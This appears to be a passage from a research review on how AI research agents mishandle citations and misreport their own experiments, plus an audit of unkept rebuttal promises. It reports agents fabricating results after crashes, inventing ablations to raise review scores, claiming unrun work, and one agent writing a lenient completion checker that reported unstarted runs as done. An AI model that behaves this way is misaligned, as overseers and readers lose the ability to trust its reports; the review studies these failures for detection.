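Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also compared each statement with every source the tool had listed, not only the one it cited. This can distinguish a claim that no listed source supports from a claim that cites the wrong source. In their illustration, three of an answer's seven citations are wrong. Two are attached to a statement that no listed source supports, and the third to a statement that another listed source supports. They report that tools often cited an irrelevant source even when a supporting one was available.

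Some of the paper's figures should be treated with caution. It gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3% in the text and 50.3% in the table, so quoting either would be faithful to the source. The judge's verdicts on support correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62 in 100 checks). The figures for statements that no listed source supports look even less reliable, because for three of the tools the shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%, although nothing in the definitions requires this.

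An earlier audit, SourceCheckup by Wu and colleagues (2025), found that 50–90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by the sources they cited, according to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). These figures look worse than those from newer audits, but one unsupported statement is enough to fail a whole response. If each statement independently had a 90% chance of being supported, 41% of five-statement responses would fail. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, which is within the range of the newer audits.

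*Who is the Agent to Blame?* uses a broader measure, citation recall, which is the share of sentences needing a citation that have one that supports them. A missing citation therefore also counts as a failure. On 20 questions, three leading open-source research systems had recall of 58.7% (Nvidia's AI-Q), 28.5% (MS-Agent) and 7.1% (TrajectoryKit). MS-Agent's score is low partly because its final reports sometimes cite the internal identifiers of its notes, which mean nothing to a reader, instead of the web pages behind them. This is a handoff failure because the system had the right addresses but did not put them in the report.

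*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (September 2026) suggests that misplaced citations are common in chatbots too. The researchers checked each claim against all the pages a chatbot had cited or retrieved. Among supported claims, the attached citation was the most common source of support, but it accounted for only 30–46% of them. Other claims were supported by a page cited elsewhere in the answer or by a search result the chatbot never cited. In ChatGPT's answers, these claims scored nearly as high for factuality (3.35 and 3.33) as those with the right citation (3.47). A reader who followed the attached link could therefore wrongly conclude that a true claim had no basis.

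Onweller and colleagues tested models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are older than GPT-6 Astra, the model in Liu's note-writing experiments. The results from Onweller and colleagues give no reason to assume that support scores improve steadily with newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5 on support, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 7 points above Sonnet 4.5.

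### How often people misrepresent their sources

People also cite sources for things those sources do not say. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared about 32,000 quotations in medical publications with their sources. In this literature, a quotation is any claim with a reference, whether or not it repeats the source's words. Baethge and Jergas estimate that 16.9% of quotations were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1–20.0%).

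Major errors, which seriously misrepresent the source, affected 8.0% of quotations and made up about half of all quotation errors. One example is the claim that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, supported by citations to sources that never mention the condition. Minor errors affected 7.8% of quotations and include writing "42 patients" when the source describes 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

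An earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), estimated a total error rate of 25.4% and a major error rate of 11.9%. The new review gives lower figures, but it adjusts for studies that report only how many references they checked, since authors often cite the same reference more than once. With the same adjustment, the 28 older studies give a total error rate of 17.0%, so the lower figures do not mean that authors became more careful. Baethge and Jergas found no improvement in quotations published from 1984 to 2022.

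The 16.9% human error rate also includes secondary quotations, where the cited source repeats a claim from another work. An AI audit would normally pass these because the cited page contains the claim. Without them, the rate is about 16%, compared with failure rates of 23–61% for the frontier models in Onweller and colleagues' benchmark.

Most of those models therefore appear to do worse than medical authors, but how much worse is uncertain. The studies of human authors mostly covered peer-reviewed articles, and their results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. The 24 studies that needed no adjustment averaged 21.5%, close to Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate of 23%. A fair comparison would have the same assessors check human and AI reports on the same questions.

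Fabricated citations are still uncommon in published papers, but they are increasing. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports that GPTZero found them in 53 of 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites an audit of three language-technology conferences, in which the share of papers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. These are shares of papers, so they can't be compared directly with error rates per quotation.

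### Citations added after the sentence

Unsupported claims may arise when a system writes a sentence first and finds a source for it later. *CITADEL*, by Seredensky, Iddings and Small, describes a report-writing system whose first draft of a report on Hawaiian pizza had no citations. A second agent rated the draft 5 out of 5 for accuracy and 2 for citation quality, and described the missing references as understandable in a first round. The system gathers more evidence for later drafts, but if a sentence in the first draft came from a particular passage, a later round has to find that passage again.

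Wallat and colleagues distinguish between a source supporting a claim and the model having used that source to write it. They call it "post-rationalization" when a model answers from memory and then cites a document that seems to agree, though the citation may still be correct. In one AI-Q report, the main agent cited a Japanese study of how much consumers would pay for safer food. Parts of its claim were not in the notes it had received, but some of those points are in the cited study. The model had probably learned them in training. Those points could pass a check against the cited page but would fail one against the agent's notes.

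Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a model trained to answer from supplied documents. The model first predicts which documents to cite, then writes an answer without citations, and then writes one with them. The researchers took short cited phrases from its answers, such as "Emperor Penguin", appended each to a different document, and ran the question again. A bare phrase states no fact, so citing the altered document would suggest that the model was matching words.

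The analysis included only cases where the phrase reappeared in the new answer. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was a random one, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had previously cited it for something else.

The 57% figure in the paper's abstract probably overstates the problem. If a passage already discusses the largest penguins, adding the words "Emperor Penguin" may turn it into real evidence for the answer. The 12% for random documents is harder to explain this way. Both results come from a single 2024 model, so neither is an estimate for current research agents.

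*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes a study by van Dort and Heuss (2026) of the internal workings of a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

A system that adds citations after writing can avoid errors by searching for a page that contains the whole claim and deleting the sentence if it finds none. The risk is that it may accept a page just because it is on the right topic. Onweller and colleagues' results are consistent with this, with relevance scores above 80% and much lower support. But they did not record when each citation was added, so their results cannot show how often this happens.

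### Similar passages and ignored documents

In the test with planted phrases, Command R+ was almost five times as likely to cite an altered document when the document was related to the question as when it was random. Deep research agents collect many related documents, such as the two World Bank papers on central banks' reserves, so a drafting stage can reproduce a figure correctly and still cite the wrong paper for it.

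A system may also give little weight to the document its search ranked highest. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, studied this in simple systems where a retriever ranks ten short passages and a language model, the generator, answers from them. They scored each passage's influence on the answer by rerunning the generator with different subsets of the passages and measuring how the probability of its original answer changed.

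The retriever's top-ranked passage was not among the three that most influenced the answer in 16.0–77.5% of queries, depending on the models and the question set. If the ranking were unrelated to the passages' influence, this would happen in about 70% of queries. At the top of the range, the ranking was therefore almost useless for predicting which passages the generator used.

Ignoring the top passage is not always a mistake, because the retrievers relied heavily on matching keywords and the passage they ranked first may not have contained the answer. Still, the two components agreed closely more often when the answer contained the correct label.

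Randl and colleagues measured what influenced the answers, not what the systems cited. Their result would explain citation errors if a generator took a fact from the sixth passage and the system cited the first because it ranked highest, which is plausible but which they did not test. Their generators were also small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the passages averaged only 50 to 90 words, while research agents use larger models and much longer documents.

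### Notes that merge several documents

The best evidence about research agents themselves concerns compressed notes. A note can lose the link between a fact and its source even when it lists every source. In the Hawaiian pizza example, a search agent answered a question about the public's reaction in five sentences, then listed three sources with one-line descriptions. The agent didn't indicate which source supported which sentence, so a writer working only from the note would have to guess.

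*Who is the Agent to Blame?* compares how often agents make mistakes when passing on material from one document and when combining several. The researchers sampled up to 200 items from each kind of agent and checked them against what that agent had received. They counted unsupported statements and missing or incomplete citations as mistakes.

| What the agent or search tool passes on | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
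|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from one document | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Summary of one document | none produced | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summary of all the results for one search | 62.0% | none produced | none produced |
| Research notes drawn from several documents | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |

In AI-Q, 79% of the mistakes in research notes were statements that the agent's input did not fully support, so more than half of the sampled sentences had this problem. The automated checker agreed with human annotators on only 76% of 50 sentences, but the differences in the table are too large for its errors to explain.

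Weaker models could be part of the explanation, because AI-Q and MS-Agent use smaller models to take notes than to write the report. But TrajectoryKit uses the same model throughout, and its error rate still rose from 14.9% for summaries of single pages to 50.0% for notes that combined several. Models can also be fairly accurate with one paper at a time. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* cites a 2026 study in which GPT-4 Turbo answered eight questions about journal articles with 86–98% accuracy.

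The researchers tested whether compressed notes cause citation errors in the final report by giving AI-Q's main agent extracts from the cited pages instead of the notes. Across 50 questions, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and report quality did not clearly change. Each recall figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the gain could be due to chance. Citation precision, which penalises citations that don't belong, rose from 87.6% to 94.1%, which is somewhat stronger evidence of an effect.

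A much simpler change had almost the same effect on recall. When the researchers kept the notes but told the main agent not to use information without a citation, recall rose to 69.6%. With either change, about 30% of the sentences that needed a citation still had none that supported them.

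## Do AI research systems report their own experiments accurately?

Some AI research assistants run experiments and then write papers about them. The writing stage works from a results file produced by the experiment stage, and it can misreport those results. This handoff should be easier to check than a citation, because the paper, code and results are all in one folder. Even so, in one recent benchmark, most papers did not match the work behind them.

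In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems. For each problem, an agent received the original paper with its code and data, worked without a time limit, and submitted a new paper with code and logs. A submission had to pass an integrity check for honest reporting, include all the required files and meet the scientist's standard. Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed the integrity check: 11 from GPT-6 Astra, 6 from GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 from Claude Opus 5.5. No submission met all three conditions.

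For the integrity check, an LLM judge applied about 18 criteria to each paper, and a paper had to meet all of them to pass. Claude Opus 5.5 met 90% of the criteria, but only 4 of its 15 papers passed. Nine would have passed if the pass mark had been 90% of the criteria. The six agents with no passes met only 54–67% of the criteria, and none of their papers would have passed at the lower mark either, so the strictness of the check doesn't explain their results.

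### What the failed papers got wrong

Lee and colleagues found that 90 papers did not match their code, 85 gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work the agent had never completed. Many papers had more than one of these problems. Only two presented values typed into the program (hard-coded results) as if the program had computed them.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed all 540 judgments from this benchmark, four per submission, to see which criteria the papers failed.

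| What the criterion requires | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| The paper matches the code | 52% |
| Reported numbers trace to recorded results | 38% |
| The paper discloses what the agent held fixed | 32% |
| The agent followed the method it stated in advance | 27% |
| Claims about what the agent ran are true | 26% |
| The paper reports baseline results honestly | 8% |
| The paper does not report results selectively | 5% |
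| No result is hard-coded | 1% |

Typically, the paper's description is close to what the agent did but inaccurate. One paper reports 400 rounds of training when the logs show 320, and another reports ten runs with different random seeds when the agent completed nine.

An example from Lee and colleagues shows how such a gap can arise. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a completion checker that took its list of experiments from the launch script instead of the plan, so the checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete although four planned runs had never started. This is a handoff failure between planning and execution. Lee and colleagues found similarly lenient self-checks in 58 of the 64 runs they inspected.

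Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *RIDAR*, also found that reporting was the weak point. Their automated detector examined 300 runs from six other combinations of model and agent software, and flagged 3,964 violations of research integrity in 299 of them. Misreported results and inflated claims of contribution made up 57.6% of the violations. In a separate test against expert annotations, about 87% of the detector's findings were correct. A typical run had about 13 findings, so finding at least one in nearly every run is little indication of how serious they were.

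### Real numbers in the wrong place

To find out where unsupported numbers come from, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, 158 could be traced to the result that the paper described and 53 could not. Forty-seven of those 53 appeared in the agent's files only as something else, such as the result of a different experiment, metric or run. The other 6 had no apparent source. After correcting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers existed elsewhere in the files.

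This is misattribution, like citing the wrong paper for a correct number. It is a handoff failure if the experiment stage recorded the number correctly but the writing stage attributed it to something else.

One paper on quantum simulation credits its new method with a fidelity of 0.9992, but in the agent's files that result belongs to the baseline the method was compared with. Fidelity measures how close a simulated state is to the correct one, and 1 is perfect. Searching the files for 0.9992 would appear to confirm the paper's claim, because they list the baseline's final fidelity as 0.99920.

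| What the paper reports | What the number is in the files |
|---|---|
| Fidelity of the proposed method: 0.9992 | Fidelity of the baseline |
| Error of the proposed method: 0.045 | A standard deviation from a different run |
| Error of a control condition: 0.144 | Error of a different version of the model |
| Average error over three seeds | The error for one seed, or a different kind of error |
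| Multiplier for extra quantum operations: 1.57 | A step that took 1.57 seconds |
| Result for a model component: 0.1000 | A training setting |

In the labelled samples, a check that searches the files for each claim's number accepted 87–95% of the unsupported claims. Some pass because the number is in the files but misattributed. Others pass by coincidence, because an agent's folder can contain thousands of values. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested for coincidental matches by adding 7 to the last digit of each number, which turns 0.4583 into 0.4590. Of the altered numbers, 88% still matched a value in the files.

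That 88% also weakens the study's main conclusion. An invented number would probably match some unrelated value too, and an annotator could then label it as coming from the wrong source. Altered numbers may match more easily than invented ones because they are close to real results. Even so, the "four in five" figure alone can't show that misattribution is more common than invention.

The kind of match is better evidence. The fidelity of 0.9992 is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the files contain the same value for the same metric in the run that the paper used for comparison. The 1.57 seconds matched an unrelated line, so it could easily be a coincidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say only a few numbers matched unrelated lines, but they don't count how many fit each pattern. They could estimate the effect of chance by mixing altered numbers into the sample and having annotators label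 them without knowing which were altered.

The researchers also excluded whole numbers from the sample because most were counts and years. The sample therefore could not include the false claims about ten seeds and 400 rounds of training. The "four in five" figure describes reported measurements, not false statements in general.

### Checking where a number came from

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that tests whether a number belongs to the result the paper describes. It uses no language model. In one of their examples, a paper gives the "half-chain entropy" of a simulated system as 0.8749 bits. The checker works in five steps:

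1. **Extract the claim.** The checker takes the number and the words around it. In a table, it uses the row label, column heading and caption.
2. **Find candidate values.** It looks for values that round to 0.8749 in the result files that the agent's programs wrote. It finds two, including 0.87487. It ignores the agent's notes, code and drafts, since a number there is not evidence that an experiment produced it, and it also leaves out large blocks of raw data.
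3. **Compare the context.** It counts the words that the claim shares with each candidate's label and file name. The best candidate here has the label "half_chain_entropy_bits" and scores 0.38.
4. **Try decoys.** It repeats the search with ten nearby values between 0.8739 and 0.8759. If a wrong value scores as well as the real one, the match could be a coincidence.
5. **Apply the threshold.** It certifies the number if the score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every decoy. The entropy figure passes.

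The score in the third step is

score = shared words ÷ √(different words in the two contexts combined × words in the claim's context).

If the claim's context had nine words and the candidate's had seven, with four in common, the score would be 4/√(12 × 9), or about 0.38. Contexts of that size would need at least two shared words to pass the threshold. The false result of 0.1000 matched 24 values in the files, but the best match, the training setting, scored 0.11. This was just below the threshold, so the checker did not certify the result.

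The checker certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were traceable (92%, 95% CI 84–97%). The researchers had fixed the checker's threshold before they labelled any numbers. They compared the checker with an LLM verifier, Claude Opus 5.5, which received the passage and the three best candidates from the files.

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted, out of 158 | Unsupported numbers accepted, out of 53 |
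|---|---|---|
| Search for the number | 158 | 50 |
| Context score alone | 95 | 8 |
| Context score and decoys | 78 | 7 |
| LLM verifier | about 150 | 19 |

In this sample, the checker's results depend mostly on context. Adding decoys made it reject one more unsupported number and 17 more traceable ones. Decoys mainly help prevent coincidental matches, since they reduced the share of deliberately altered numbers that the checker accepted from 18.9% to 1.3%.

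The LLM verifier accepted nearly three times as many unsupported numbers as the checker, but it also accepted about twice as many numbers in total. About 11% of the numbers it accepted were unsupported, compared with 8% for the checker. The difference is small for a reader who relies only on accepted numbers, but large for an auditor looking for misattribution, because the LLM verifier missed more than a third of the unsupported numbers. The two methods work well together, since among 129 numbers that the researchers had not used for tuning, both accepted the same 52, and 51 of those were traceable.

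### "Not verified" does not mean "false"

The checker certified an estimated 23% of the reported results in the held-out test papers. At the same rates, a paper with 100 results would have 23 certified numbers, about 22 of them traceable, and 77 uncertified numbers, about 44 of them traceable. Rejecting every uncertified number would therefore discard more traceable numbers than untraceable ones, about 44 compared with 33.

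Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. In 13 cases, the checker found the right result but scored it slightly too low, usually because the sentence described several numbers, which weakened the match. In 6 cases, a decoy matched equally well, which can happen in a dense table of similar results. In the other 18, a different entry scored higher than the correct one.

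The same caution applies to comparisons between agents. Across 99 papers, the checker certified on average 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and 8–17% in those of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute this gap to how traceable the numbers are rather than how easy the files are to read. As evidence, they report that the checker found about half of the traceable numbers both for GPT-5.6 Sol and for the other agents combined.

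However, this comparison can't settle the question. The researchers aimed to draw about 40% of each paper's labelled numbers from those the checker had certified, which pushes the detection rates for different agents closer together, whatever the true rates are. An agent with vague labels in its result files could have a low certified share even if its paper were accurate.

The benchmark's judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of Opus's numbers. The judge had only two or three criteria per paper about tracing numbers, so it may have examined only the main results. The researchers read 14 of the uncertified numbers themselves. Some were traceable but appeared in crowded sentences, while others had been computed by the agent during writing and never saved. Finding out which is more common would require a larger labelled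 sample.

### How much depends on the judge

GPT-6 Astra was both the benchmark's judge and its most successful agent, so it could have favoured its own work. Lee and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of the scientists who had proposed the problems, and they agreed on all 41 points about whether a paper had achieved its goal. But the researchers did not ask the scientists to compare the papers with their logs, so this agreement doesn't validate the integrity verdicts.

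Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 submissions with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. Claude passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Both judges found the fewest problems in OpenAI's agents and the most in the open-weight ones, so the order of the three groups does not appear to come from GPT-6 Astra favouring OpenAI's models. Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the difference could be due to chance.

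Some of the disagreement about individual papers may also be noise, because Claude graded 26 of the 30 submissions only once. In Lee and colleagues' own test, Claude reached the same integrity verdict in all four attempts for only 69% of submissions, compared with 87% for GPT-6 Astra. However, Claude passed seven papers that GPT-6 Astra had failed and failed only one that GPT-6 Astra had passed, which suggests that Claude is more lenient. The software around the two judges also differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the leniency comes from the model. The figure of 21 passes out of 135 is best read as the result of one strict judge.

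### When no experiment produced the result

Earlier evidence pointed more to fabrication. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) had Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carry out experiments for ten machine-learning research tasks. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. The logs showed that this often began when an experiment crashed or a software package was missing. The agent then generated plausible results instead of reporting the failure, even when instructed not to fabricate anything.

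This is consistent with the finding that many unsupported numbers are misattributed, because the two studies examine different points in the pipeline. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker tests whether the paper matches the files, not whether a real experiment produced the files. If an agent saves simulated results in a file and copies them accurately into the paper, those numbers count as traceable.

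Models have also improved since Chen and colleagues' study. *YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026) ran the benchmark's original agent on its ten-task subset with newer models. The agent's average score for scientific soundness rose from 2.5 out of 10 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The newer score is still low, and soundness covers much more than fabrication.

AI systems can also invent results later, during writing and revision. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes this happening during the development of a system that extends a published paper. When an AI reviewer asked for more ablation studies, which test a method with parts removed, the writing agent often invented them. This raised the paper's review score. The reviewer could see only the paper, so it could not tell that the experiments had never been run.

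Telling the writing agent not to invent data was not enough. Giving it a structured summary of each experiment's settings and results helped more. The researchers also had software convert the ablation results directly into tables for the paper, which greatly reduced copying errors. They don't report how often each problem occurred before and after these changes, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

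Miyai and colleagues used an AI system to generate 18 papers, six from each of three published papers, and chose the one that looked most accurate from each set. At least two of the three chosen papers described additional experiments that the system had never run. In one, the method section included a step that was switched off in the code. Some of the papers they didn't choose had higher review scores but contained more false numbers and claims.

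An invented ablation is a stage failure, because no earlier stage had a correct result to pass on. Describing a disabled step as part of the method is a handoff failure, because the code showed that the experiment didn't use it. The distinction affects the remedy, since copying results automatically from files can prevent many misattributed numbers but can't supply results for an experiment that never ran.

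A traceable number can also mislead. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite *InnovationEval*, a 2026 study in which agents did many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and barely mentioned the selection or omitted it. Each number came from a real run of the right method, so tracing it to its source would not reveal the problem.

It is unclear whether people report their experiments more accurately than AI systems do, because journals rarely have access to the files behind a paper. The closest large study, cited by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, checked about 250,000 p-values in psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. The study tested only whether the numbers in a paper agreed with one another, not whether they came from the right experiment.

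The same problem limits checks on AI systems outside benchmarks. Of the research systems surveyed in *Autonomous Research Agents*, 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds and execution records needed to reconstruct a run. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes that agents record the link between each claim and its evidence as they work. A checker could then look up a claim's source directly instead of inferring it from nearby words.

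## How often do authors promise reviewers a revision and not make it?

A reply to reviewers often describes changes that nobody has made yet. In the screening example, the reply promised to label the detection figure, but the revised report had no label. Kong and colleagues, discussing AI systems that write such replies, cite a finding that authors fail to keep about 25% of these promises. That estimate comes from an audit of conference papers by human authors, some of whom may have used AI tools. The audit did not record AI use or test any automated pipeline.

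### Why nobody checks

At a machine-learning conference, several reviewers comment on each submitted paper and score it. The authors respond in a rebuttal, and the reviewers may change their scores before the conference accepts or rejects the paper. If the paper is accepted, they later submit a final version, called the camera-ready, so they can make the changes promised in the rebuttal after the decision. At journals, revisions usually come before the decision. Ruan and Gurevych (2026), in *Author-in-the-Loop Response Generation and Evaluation*, note that journal authors argue from revisions they have already made, while conference authors describe revisions they plan to make.

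Authors have good reason to promise a lot. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, raised 23% of their scores after the rebuttal in 2025. ICLR accepted 55.7% of the papers whose scores rose and 7.8% of those whose scores stayed the same. Much can therefore depend on the exchange, though these figures don't show that promises raise scores, since better papers may also get better rebuttals.

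After the decision, reviewers and organisers rarely look at the paper again. Some conferences accept papers on condition that authors make specific changes under supervision, but most do not. ICLR publishes its reviews and replies, so in principle any reader could compare them with the final paper, but EMNLP, a language-technology conference, did not release its 2024 discussions.

### An audit of 89,000 commitments

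In *Commitment Checklist*, Chen and Gurevych (2026) used language models to compare replies from both conferences with the final papers. One model read each reply alongside the reviewers' comments, copied out every commitment word for word, and matched it to the comment it answered. An LLM judge then received the commitment, the comment and the final paper, and answered yes or no to whether the paper contained the promised content. The judge could also point to evidence, such as a table or section.

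| | ICLR 2025 | EMNLP 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 7,192 | 1,050 |
| Commitments | 84,739 | 4,320 |
| Average per paper (median) | 11.8 (11) | 4.1 (3) |
| Most in one paper | 59 | 21 |
| Judged fulfilled | 75.9% | 72.9% |

The average ICLR paper had 2.8 commitments that the judge did not find in the final version, and the average EMNLP paper had 1.1.

The audit's definition of a commitment covers more than promises about the future. The instructions to the extracting model also list "We have added…" and "We push this to future work…" as examples. The first reports a finished change, which ICLR authors can make by uploading a new PDF during the discussion. Such changes should be easy to find in the final paper, so including them probably raises the share judged fulfilled. The second is a polite refusal, and it is unclear what the final paper would have to contain to fulfil it.

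The judge also did not receive the original submission. If authors promised to explain a term better and changed nothing, the judge could find the old explanation and count the promise as kept. In one of Chen and Gurevych's own examples, the system marks a promise to shorten a sentence as broken because the sentence is unchanged, a check that requires two versions of the paper.

### What the authors left out

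Chen and Gurevych sorted the unfulfilled commitments by type and gave each type fixed ratings for severity (how much the omission harms the science) and difficulty (how hard the change is to make).

| What is missing | Severity | Difficulty | ICLR 2025 | EMNLP 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments or comparisons | High | High | 28.1% | 31.5% |
| Theory or proofs | High | High | 2.8% | 0.9% |
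| Discussion or limitations | High | Low | 16.5% | 18.0% |
| Clear concepts or definitions | High | Low | 8.1% | 7.3% |
| Code or data | High | Low | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| Figures or examples | Low | High | 13.6% | 11.6% |
| Changes to structure or appendix | Low | Low | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Corrections to typos or writing | Low | Low | 7.5% | 9.3% |
| Citations | Low | Low | 3.6% | 5.9% |
| Other | Unknown | Unknown | 6.8% | 4.9% |

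Missing experiments are the largest group of unfulfilled commitments at both conferences. At ICLR, the judge marked 24% of commitments as unfulfilled, and 28% of those were missing experiments, or about 7% of all commitments. About 60% of the unfulfilled commitments are of a type rated high in severity, and nearly half of those are also rated easy. A shortage of computing power can't explain why an author fails to write a promised paragraph on limitations.

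The table doesn't show that authors break promises about experiments at a higher rate than other promises. Chen and Gurevych say that authors promise experiments most often, so experiments would top the list even if authors broke every kind of promise at the same rate. To compare the rates, the researchers would also have to sort the fulfilled promises by type.

An earlier study of journal articles, *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing* (2021), gives some reason to expect a difference. Authors changed their manuscripts in response to 81.8% of reviewers' comments, but to only 16 of 43 requests for alternative or additional analyses. When they made no change, they usually explained why. These figures concern requests rather than promises, and an author who openly declines a request hasn't broken a promise.

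The severity ratings are also crude because each one applies to a whole type of promise. A promise to define one minor symbol is rated high severity, while a promise to add a figure is rated low even if the main argument depends on the figure.

### Half of the ICLR papers had no camera-ready version

Chen and Gurevych write that they compared the replies with camera-ready papers. They used only accepted papers for EMNLP, but for ICLR they collected all papers with reviews and replies. According to the ICLR (2025) fact sheet, the conference accepted 3,704 of 11,603 submissions, so at least 3,488 of the 7,192 papers in the audit, or 48%, were rejected or withdrawn. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2025 Venue Overview* counts 4,911 rejections and 2,993 withdrawals, which is more than enough to account for those papers.

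For these papers, the "final version" was presumably the last PDF the authors uploaded. An author who promised an experiment "for the camera-ready" and was then rejected had no camera-ready to put it in. The experiment may have appeared in a later submission elsewhere, but the audit would still count the promise as broken.

This could change the result considerably. Suppose accepted and rejected papers had equally many commitments, and 35% of those for rejected papers went unfulfilled. The rate for accepted papers would then be about 14%, not 24%. The error could also be in the opposite direction if, for rejected papers, authors mostly reported changes they had already uploaded. ICLR's decisions are public, so the researchers could settle this by splitting the existing results into accepted and rejected papers.

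The EMNLP figure avoids this problem, and at 27% it is slightly higher than ICLR's. Rejected papers therefore can't be the only reason the judge found so many broken promises.

### How accurate was the judge?

With 84,739 commitments, chance variation in the sample hardly matters. The larger uncertainty is how often the judge was wrong.

To test this, Chen and Gurevych had native English speakers, recruited through the website Prolific, label 600 commitments. They measured how often another evaluator accepted a labeller's answer as correct. Human evaluators accepted 72.9% of the answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 75.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 78.0% and GPT-5 74.1%. Chen and Gurevych conclude that the models come close to human agreement, and that an accuracy of about 75% would spare most authors from false alarms.

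The acceptance rates can't support the second conclusion because they combine false alarms with missed broken promises. A judge that always answered "fulfilled" would never raise a false alarm, and would agree about 75% of the time with a labeller who found 75% of promises fulfilled. The labels are also uncertain if other people accept only 73% of them.

The two kinds of error have standard measures. Here, sensitivity is the share of broken promises that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of kept promises that it correctly passes. The share it flags in total is

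observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If both measures are 90%, an observed rate of 24% means a true rate of (0.24 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80, or 17.5%. Authors would have broken 175 of every 1,000 commitments. The judge would flag about 158 of those and about 82 that authors had kept, so about a third of its flags would be false.

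| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate at ICLR (24% observed) | True rate at EMNLP (27% observed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 17.5% | 21% |
| 75% | 75% | almost none | 4% |
| 95% | 80% | 5% | 9% |
| 70% | 95% | 29% | 34% |

In the second row, the judge would flag 25% of commitments even if authors kept every promise, which is more than it flagged at ICLR. The published test of the judge doesn't rule out that authors broke almost none of 84,739 promises, though that is hard to believe. The true rate could also be higher than the reported one, as in the last row, if the judge often accepted old or loosely related text as evidence.

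Specificity has the greater effect here because most promises are kept, but it is also the harder of the two to achieve. To recognize a kept promise, the judge has to find the change, which may be in different words, in a figure or deep in an appendix. The ICLR papers average 28 pages, and the longest has 150. Partly kept promises add to the difficulty. If authors promise three comparisons and add two, neither "fulfilled" nor "not fulfilled" is right.

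The remedy is to calibrate the LLM judge as described earlier, separately for each conference, using experts who can see both versions of the paper. Until then, "about a quarter" is best read as the share of commitments that a language model did not find in the final paper.

### Broken promises without bad faith

Chen and Gurevych warn against treating unfulfilled commitments as dishonesty. An author may run the promised experiment and get an inconclusive result, run out of time between acceptance and the camera-ready deadline, or forget a small wording change. Reviewers also ask for many experiments that have little to do with a paper's main claims, and authors may agree to them only to get a better score.

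These cases also differ under the definitions used for pipelines. A feasible change that was promised in the reply but left out of the revision is a handoff failure. If an author promises an experiment that nobody has the time or computing power to run, the mistake is in the reply, and more careful revision wouldn't fix it. An experiment that failed and went unreported lies between the two, because the author acted on the promise but readers never learn the result. The audit can't separate these cases, since it compares only the promise and the final text.

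Chen and Gurevych propose an Author Commitment Checklist. Software would extract the commitments before the conference makes its decision and show them to the authors. Before the camera-ready deadline, the authors would run a second check on their draft. In one example, the authors promised to test their method on the MovieCoref dataset, but the software finds experiments only on other datasets. The authors can then point to the relevant section, explain why they did not do the work, or report that the software is wrong. Organisers could repeat the check on the final papers, but the basic version has no penalties.

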